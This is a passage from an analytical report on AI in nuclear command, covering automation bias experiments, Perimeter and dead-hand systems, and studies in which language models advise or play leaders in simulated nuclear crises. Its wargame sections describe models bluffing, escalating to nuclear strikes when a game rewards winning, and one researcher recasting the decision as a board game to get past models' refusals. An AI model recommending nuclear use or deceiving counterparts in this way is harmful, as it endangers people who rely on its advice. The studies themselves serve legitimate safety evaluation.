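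China publishes principles rather than details of its nuclear command. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control mentions better early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but does not explain what part AI plays in them. Saalman used technical, media and industry reports to identify functions that AI may support, including situational awareness in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. The use of AI in a bomber's sensors is not evidence that AI helps decide when the bomber takes off. China has also endorsed human control over nuclear use but has not made clear what it means by this.

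Even less is publicly known about Russia. The Soviet Perimeter system ran on fixed rules, so it is not evidence that Russia uses machine learning in its nuclear command today.

### How AI can mislead leaders before they decide

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, argues that even if AI stayed out of the launch decision, it could still shape what leaders believe when they make it. He thinks automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit. He worries more about false confidence in the information leaders receive, because much of it comes from outside the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a ban on AI inside NC3 would not cover the far larger number of ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks that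 feed into them or could do so.

A hypothetical case shows how the error could spread. An image-recognition program wrongly reports that missile launchers are leaving a base. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's intelligence, and the summary mentions the launchers without saying how anyone identified them. A second office uses that summary to raise its estimate of the threat. The President's briefing then cites the imagery, the intelligence summary and the threat estimate, which all seem to agree.

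Suppose the President receives three reports of an attack, all based on one detection. The chance of an attack was 1% beforehand, and each report is five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the reports were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 56%. Because they share one detection, the right figure is about 5%. A President who doesn't know this may deliberate carefully, with full authority to refuse, and still badly overestimate the danger.

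Organisations made this mistake long before AI, when they treated two reports from the same source as independent. Shanahan acknowledges that some of the effects may differ little from those of the past. But AI lets an office write many more such reports in a day, and readers may not know that AI was involved. An opponent could also exploit the process with faked video of a leader or false messages tailored to the indicators that analysts watch.

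He would first require officials to disclose whether generative AI had contributed to any assessment used to develop nuclear options, and have specialists trace how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. Disclosure is a sensible minimum, but it will become less useful as AI becomes common. If every page of a briefing carries the same AI label, the President also needs to know which claims depend on the same original detection.

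Cotton shares some of this concern. In the 2024 speech he called for research into cascading effects among AI models and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Scharre and Depp found that nuclear AI has a low priority, but this offers little reassurance because the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on intelligence analysis and planning, which inform leaders in a crisis. It has recently used AI for both in Iran.

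Shanahan also writes that there is "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, which Shanahan quotes in part. The statement is defensible if "directly" refers to software that would decide on or order a launch, but it is too strong as a description of plans for decision support.

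### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a danger because the system gave no alert. In nuclear warning, operators could prepare to retaliate for a reported attack that the sensor data do not support, or they could miss a real attack.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for the first kind of error among future officers. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had ten seconds or less, and part of the picture was hidden. After their first answer, they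 usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as sex, age and knowledge of AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for the cadets, or about one trial in twelve, and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap.

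The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the adviser deserved. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate in the experiment than the other. The result therefore also shows that a reassuring description can increase trust when accuracy is no higher. That matters for nuclear warning software, which nobody can test on real attacks.

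It is less clear that military training caused the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that this should matter little because the aircraft task had not changed. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public were right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they acknowledge they cannot prove what caused it. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a danger when the system gives no warning.

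The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% of trials with human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice.

An undergraduate thesis tested a situation closer to Petrov's in a survey experiment on 113 people. Each participant went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 warning indicators and one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but participants with an AI adviser read its estimate of a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and its recommendation to strike first.

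Among people whose AI adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI adviser and 9.1% of those whose adviser had already made one obvious mistake. Seeing that mistake seems to have made people look at the evidence again.

The groups were small, and the difference between 31.4% and 8.8% is about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and the experiment used only one crisis scenario. No group received the same warning from a human expert, so the experiment cannot show that people trusted the AI because it was AI. Real officers might be more careful because so much is at stake, or less careful because they are under much greater stress.

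The result still illustrates how quickly people can come to trust an adviser on little evidence. An adviser that is right only 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of being right in four crises in a row. Years of good performance would be better evidence, but might also lead operators of warning software to largely stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Exercises in which the software fails unexpectedly could help, provided that they do not teach operators to ignore it.

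### Rejecting correct advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the system is more reliable. Opaque software may encourage it. Saalman cites the Chinese specialist Lu Chuanying, who warned that a lack of transparency in nuclear control systems could make people doubt them during an emergency.

Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets were no better than the public in this respect. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of all trials and the public in 45.1%. The paper concludes that aversion was much more common than automation bias, but this is doubtful. Only about half of the AI advice was correct, so these figures imply that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. That rate probably includes trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so there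 was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues themselves caution that a person who keeps an answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

The best-known military example is from 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship had people in the loop, and they made the decision to fire. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and trusted their own mistaken judgement. Hays uses the same event to warn that automation can speed up decisions until people have no time to deliberate. Kahn and colleagues' account suggests that crews should learn when to trust the system, and Hays's that they need more time. Both can be right, because people in a hurry may dismiss a correct reading that conflicts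 with what they expect. The two sources mention the case only briefly, so it is better evidence that such an error can happen than of how often it does.

Whether rejecting a system's output counts as good judgement or algorithm aversion depends on facts that the person may not have at the time. If the attack reported in 1983 had been real, Petrov would have rejected a correct warning when he called the alarm false. Training cannot make operators reject only the wrong outputs.

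Training and procedures can take account of which mistake would do more harm. A country with secure submarines can still retaliate if its officers wrongly dismiss a warning of attack, though it may lose missiles in silos. If they wrongly dismiss a report that there is no attack, they may help start a nuclear war. Such a country should therefore make it easy for officers to question software that reports an attack, and require much stronger evidence before anyone overrides software that reports none.

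## How language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

The harm from automation bias depends partly on what the software recommends. Researchers have been testing language models in simulated crises since at least 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, direct eight invented countries through 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, report that every model escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training rewards the ones they prefer. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United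 States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Companies have since replaced those models, and two 2026 studies tested newer ones on nuclear decisions in very different ways.

### A crisis played as a game

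In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the larger nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced a move (the signal) and separately chose its actual move (the action), so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions, conventional war and limited nuclear strikes, to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities.

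Under the game's scoring, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level of escalation. A model's game against itself counts twice, once for each side.

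| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The difference between 86% and 64% is only three games. The first row may also overstate nuclear use, because two of the steps above tactical use are threats to attack cities. A model that made such a threat without using a nuclear weapon would apparently still be counted as having used one, and Payne mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

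All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that its opponent was preparing a massive first strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. The other two, both involving GPT-5.2, resulted from simulated accidents. Any action at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of moving up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

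That correction is only partly reassuring. GPT-5.2 had described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but because the game included accidents, a player who stopped a few steps short of all-out war still ran a real risk of ending up in one. Schelling made the same point about leaders who deliberately approach the brink.

### Deadlines and concessions

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use more often, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, which could run for 40 turns, it reached tactical nuclear use in one of six and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all eight and won six. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one.

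The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. One included a warning of an imminent first strike, and in another, defeat would mean the overthrow of the government. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but he thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. The rules gave models another reason to strike late. The game ended after the last turn, and the side with more territory won, so a nuclear attack on that turn could secure victory and leave the other side no turn in which to retaliate. In a real crisis, fear of retaliation would be the main reason not to attack.

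None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

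The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. A concession widened the gap in the opponent's favour and so lost territory, and no game could end in a negotiated settlement. The text of some scenarios also stated that backing down would lose the state its allies or invite new challenges. Under those conditions, a careful human player might not have conceded either. The result is still a warning to anyone building such a simulation, because a model may give more weight to the scoring rules than to the fate of the imaginary country.

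### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, built a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The team varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

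In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

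When asked the same escalation prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. Even a model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time, so the answers were not necessarily close to random. More worryingly, for 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the recommendation might change.

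Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58% of its answers. An average escalation score could hide this combination, which matters to anyone relying on the advice.

The advice also varied by country, even in otherwise identical situations. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31% of the advice to North Korea, 20% of the advice to Pakistan and 10% of the advice to the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and when the models advised China, a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the models could also be repeating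 a country's reputation in the English-language press. The benchmark cannot show which explanation is right, and this matters if an American planner asks a model how North Korea would respond.

Added pressure had a smaller effect. When the prompt included a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

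A model's advice on escalation also does little to predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. A defence ministry that had tested a model only on crises could be surprised by the model's recommendations in treaty talks.

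### Two findings about the nuclear taboo

The nuclear taboo is the norm against any use of nuclear weapons, which no state has broken since 1945. Payne concludes that it is "no impediment" to nuclear escalation by the models he tested, whereas Jensen and colleagues find their results consistent with it. Differences in which models were tested cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies included GPT-5.2.

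Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Payne reports the share of games in which a model reached nuclear use at least once, while Jensen and colleagues report the share of individual answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games.

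Payne's data allow a rough comparison by decision. He counts 28 actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or above that were followed by a turn in which the opponent could respond. Even if both sides had also reached that level on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of 658 actions, or about 11%. The gap is therefore between under 2% of answers in the benchmark and at most about 11% of actions in the games. This is still substantial, but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

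The rest of the difference probably comes from the tasks the models were given. Payne's models played a scored game with a winner against an opponent that kept escalating, and using nuclear weapons could improve their score. In the benchmark, models made one recommendation, with no score and no later turn. The benchmark's only nuclear option was "use of nuclear force", while Payne offered a tactical strike on a military target, which is easier to present as a measured step.

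Neither study fully tests the taboo against nuclear use, because that requires a situation where breaking it would bring some advantage. The benchmark's questions did not offer one. Payne's games did, but the victims were imaginary, and people playing a board game may also launch missiles they would never launch in real life. The safest reading is that these models usually avoid recommending nuclear use when asked a single question, but that this restraint can fail when a task rewards winning.

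### The same decision in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made the reward for breaking the nuclear taboo as clear as possible. A model advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in a contest over a resource against Beta, a country without them. The first nine rounds were fixed, so the model made only one decision, in the last round. Launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and Beta could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

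Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This may help explain why models seem more willing to use nuclear weapons in wargames than when questioned directly.

He tested nine models in four languages and three situations, in which Alpha was losing badly, level with Beta or already certain to win. He ran each combination 30 times. The table shows how often some of the models launched.

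| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

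Japanese made the three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro more restrained in at least some situations. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Another language can also make a model more dangerous. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in about half of the English runs but in every French and Portuguese run. Testing a model only in English could therefore make it seem more or less dangerous than it is in other languages.

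The language the model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in for the situation in which Alpha was winning. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. Claude had translated the prompts into Japanese, which might have affected the main experiment. But the translation cannot explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both groups received the same English prompt.

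Such results appear fragile. Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs when given no instruction about how to reason, but in 93% when told to do all its analysis in English. Switching its reasoning to Japanese changed the rate by about as much.

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims. The models' Japanese reasoning mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths more often, though the word "Hiroshima" appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. In English, Claude Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent's explanation is plausible, but these data can't establish it. The model may have refrained because it considered the victims, or it may have added moral language to a choice it would have made anyway.

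### Asking for less escalation

If wording has such a large effect, users might be able to reduce escalation by changing it. Elbaum and Panter tested this by running a small model, Mistral-7B, in the wargame that Rivera and colleagues had designed. They ran each version of the game ten times and scored each country's actions, giving negative scores for de-escalation and 60 for a nuclear attack.

The researchers first lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell from about six across all ten runs to none. A similar request to balance objectives against the risk of provoking opponents cut the score by only 28%, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8%.

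One small model, Mistral-7B, is too little evidence for Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Payne's larger models also had to reflect before every action, including on the risk of miscalculation, and they still used nuclear weapons in most games. The results may differ because the most effective prompt for Mistral-7B asked it to think and also told it which kind of action to favor.

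A user who wants support for a strike could write a prompt that favours escalation. A model told to de-escalate might also give bad advice when a firm threat would have deterred an attack. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so their scores show less escalation, not better judgement. Lowering a model's temperature setting does not ensure better judgement either, since it can make the model repeat a bad recommendation more reliably.

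### What experts would have done

None of the three 2026 studies gave the same task to human experts. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders were not competing for points in a game that ended on turn 15. A fair comparison would have officials or officers play the same game. Payne also points out that the historical record is short and contains no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers, so it cannot show how strong the human taboo against using nuclear weapons would be under greater pressure.

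Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with experts, but they used older models and offered no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues left experts out of their benchmark partly because experts disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. They recommend such a comparison for future work. Until someone makes it, researchers cannot tell whether a language model is more likely than a human adviser to recommend nuclear use.

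The results also go out of date quickly. The three studies each used a different version of Claude Sonnet, and Touchent warns that companies can change a model without notice, so the same test may later give different rates. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues therefore argue that each system needs testing in the form people will use. The general weaknesses, such as sensitivity to wording, are more likely to carry over to new models than any particular percentage.

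### Exploring escalation without deciding

Some people want language models to help planners think through how a nuclear crisis might develop, though few propose that a model should decide on nuclear use. Payne argues that models can play thousands of games that would be far too expensive to run with people, provided that researchers first establish where the models' reasoning does and doesn't resemble human reasoning.

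Peters (2026) wrote *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation. He wants military planners to use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to different strikes, as one input among several. In his invented example, a model estimates a 68% chance that China would answer a conventional attack on a naval base with large conventional attacks, and a 10% chance that it would destroy the American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon. He argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

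The argument depends on that condition, which nobody has shown to hold for nuclear crises. A planner could obtain the 10% by running a model 100 times and counting the nuclear responses, but that would measure how often the model gives that answer, not how likely China is to act that way. The figure could change with the model's temperature setting or the language of the prompt while China's intentions stayed the same. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they give a 10% chance of rain, but war planners have no past nuclear exchanges to check a model against.

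Payne's games also show that predictions can fail when the stakes are highest. GPT-5.2 often made threats it didn't carry out, and its opponents came to discount them. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional war, but GPT-5.2 attacked with nuclear weapons on that same turn. Gemini had based its forecast on a real pattern in GPT-5.2's behaviour, which had changed because of the approaching deadline.

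Planners have better reason to use models to suggest possibilities than to estimate their probability. That game could lead a planner to ask whether an adversary might ignore a real warning after several empty ones. The idea is worth testing against history, intelligence and the judgement of specialists, even if the simulation gives no reliable estimate of how often it would happen. Planners would need to keep the model's percentages out of any briefing for leaders, who could easily treat a figure from an exercise as a forecast in a crisis.

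Such exercises can also leave out the options that matter most. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added. On arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list had not offered. Payne's games did offer concessions, but the models never made any, so planners using those games to look for ways out of a crisis would have seen no example of a leader conceding to end one.

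## Automated retaliation and automated threats

Leaders can reject bad advice from a language model, but a dead-hand system is designed for when no leader may be left to decide. It makes wholly or partly automatic retaliation possible after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, and two American analysts have proposed one for the United States. A government could also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down, since persuasion would not stop an automated launch.

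### How Perimeter works

Perimeter stays off in peacetime. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book on Russia's arsenal, lists three conditions for retaliating without a direct order from the supreme commander. He must have given permission beforehand, probably early in the conflict. Equipment must confirm that contact with him has been lost, and detectors must have registered nuclear explosions on national territory. If all three are met, a central or reserve command post can launch missiles with its own codes.

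Accounts of Perimeter describe much the same sequence. Once the General Staff, the top military command, switches the system on, sensors monitor for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detect one, the system checks its link to the General Staff. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes an account from Wired magazine in which the system shuts down if the link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, because someone is presumably alive to give orders. If the link has failed, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

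The attack may have destroyed the ordinary communication lines, so command rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, Soviet forces tested a system for relaying launch orders by rocket, according to *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). The General Staff sent an activation message, containing part of the unlock codes, to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile launched from its silo towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

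### The officers in the bunker

Most accounts put at least one person at the end of this sequence, but they disagree about what that person does. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest runs automatically. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes three officers deep underground who launch the command rockets. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan was for the rockets to launch automatically unless a stop order arrived in time, but planners rejected it because they might be unable to stop the process, and the rockets now need a human order.

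Soviet insiders interviewed for the Pentagon disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in 1992 that nobody would need to push a button, though the system would be on only in a crisis. Nine months later the missile designer Viktor Surikov said that his team had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin himself. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had found such triggers too dangerous and unreliable, while several other interviewees said that the trigger had entered service (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal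 U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

Surikov's testimony is somewhat credible because a designer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work. The command rockets are also much better documented than the automatic trigger. The safest conclusion is that Perimeter was partly automatic and probably needed a person to launch it.

The officer in the bunker would have very little control in the fuller sense discussed earlier. They could refuse to launch, but would know little more than that the sensors had detected explosions and the link was dead. The journalist Thompson (2009) points out that soldiers are trained to follow checklists. When he asked Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

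The evidence about Perimeter's present state is much weaker. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was modernising it and keeping it on combat alert. Yarynich told Thompson that upgrades were continuous, but he wasn't sure whether the officer would now use a button or a key. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it "may still be active in some form today". None of these sources gives evidence that Russia has added AI to the system.

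### The case for automatic retaliation

A state gains most from killing an opponent's leaders if their deaths prevent retaliation. Suppose a surprise attack on a capital has a 60% chance of stopping any launch order. If the defender has an automatic retaliation system, or dead hand, that works 90% of the time, the chance of preventing retaliation falls to 6%, and the attacker has much less reason to try.

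A dead hand could also make the defender's leaders more patient. A leader who receives an unconfirmed warning can switch the system on and wait. Because the system launches only after explosions on the ground, a false alarm like the one in 1983 could not set it off. If the warning is true, the surviving missiles can still retaliate after the leader's death. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces a passage of Thompson's article in which a Russian source named Zheleznyakov says the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads".

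But a dead hand protects only the launch order and not the missiles, so leaders still have a reason to launch before an attack lands if it would destroy most of the silos. Soviet planners went on preparing to do so. As evidence, Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Moscow could send a launch decision to every site in 13 seconds and that the missiles needed only 60 seconds to get ready. It is therefore doubtful that Perimeter made Soviet leaders much more patient, whatever its designers intended.

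The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, although a doomsday machine seems useless if nobody knows about it, as the title character of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* complains. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), offers two explanations besides habitual secrecy. Moscow feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and it had built the system partly to deter itself. Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders in secret, because only they had to know that they could safely wait. But it could not deter an attacker who had never heard of it from trying to kill those leaders, because the attacker would still expect to gain by doing so.

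Waiting for explosions does not rule out every mistake either. Suppose that during a crisis a terrorist's bomb, or one of the country's own weapons, explodes near Moscow and cuts the General Staff's communication links. The sensors and the dead links would indicate an attack, and the officers in the bunker might have no way to tell that no state had attacked. Even in a real attack, the sensors would not show who had caused the explosions, and a system built to launch everything would do so whether one warhead had exploded or a thousand.

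### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States might need a dead hand of its own. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond, so an attack might cripple American nuclear command before the President could give an order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

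The proposal leaves a difficult choice about what should trigger the system. If the system waits for nuclear explosions, it can use fixed rules, as Perimeter did, and has little need for AI. If it acts on warning data, it saves time but is vulnerable to the kind of false alarms that people have caught in the past. It also depends on which data its builders choose to give it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise in 1983.

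Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who favour many nuclear uses of AI, reject this one because they think accountable people must make the moral decision to use nuclear weapons. Yarynich, in an extract in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, praises Perimeter for removing "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". Relieving leaders of that responsibility might make them calmer in a crisis, but millions of people could then die without anyone having looked at the facts and decided that they should.

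The United States has dealt with the same problem by delegating authority to people. Blair (2014) writes that successive presidents gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, whereas the Soviet Union, whose political culture could not accept such delegation, relied on bunkers and a dead hand. Delegation has its own dangers, but a commander can at least question a report or wait for another. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the United States also had its own command rockets. A state can therefore make sure its launch orders get through without automating the decision to launch.

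A country could still end up with something close to a dead hand without choosing to build one. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* acknowledges that no Pentagon plan resembles the runaway computers in films, but argues that the plans would develop the building blocks of a highly automated command system. People might keep the final authority to launch but have a smaller part in the decisions leading up to it.

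### Making a threat by giving up control

Perimeter was defensive. A state that wants to seize territory, by contrast, has trouble making its nuclear threats believable if the opponent can retaliate.

Strategists compare a nuclear confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Automating a launch would similarly remove the leader's chance to reconsider.

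Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" is a milder way to gain the same advantage. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die, but one climber can move closer to the edge, which raises the danger to both and may make the other give in. That climber can choose how much risk to run and can step back. A leader who automates a launch runs a much greater risk, because the system carries out the threat if the opponent does not give in.

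A state's claim to have automated its nuclear retaliation might deter opponents even if they doubt it. Suppose an ally is deciding whether to defend an invaded country. Backing down would mean a loss of 20 and a nuclear attack a loss of 100, so the ally will back down if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%. It puts that chance at 5% if a human leader decides and 90% if a computer does. It will therefore back down if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that the computer is in control.

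### An invasion of Estonia

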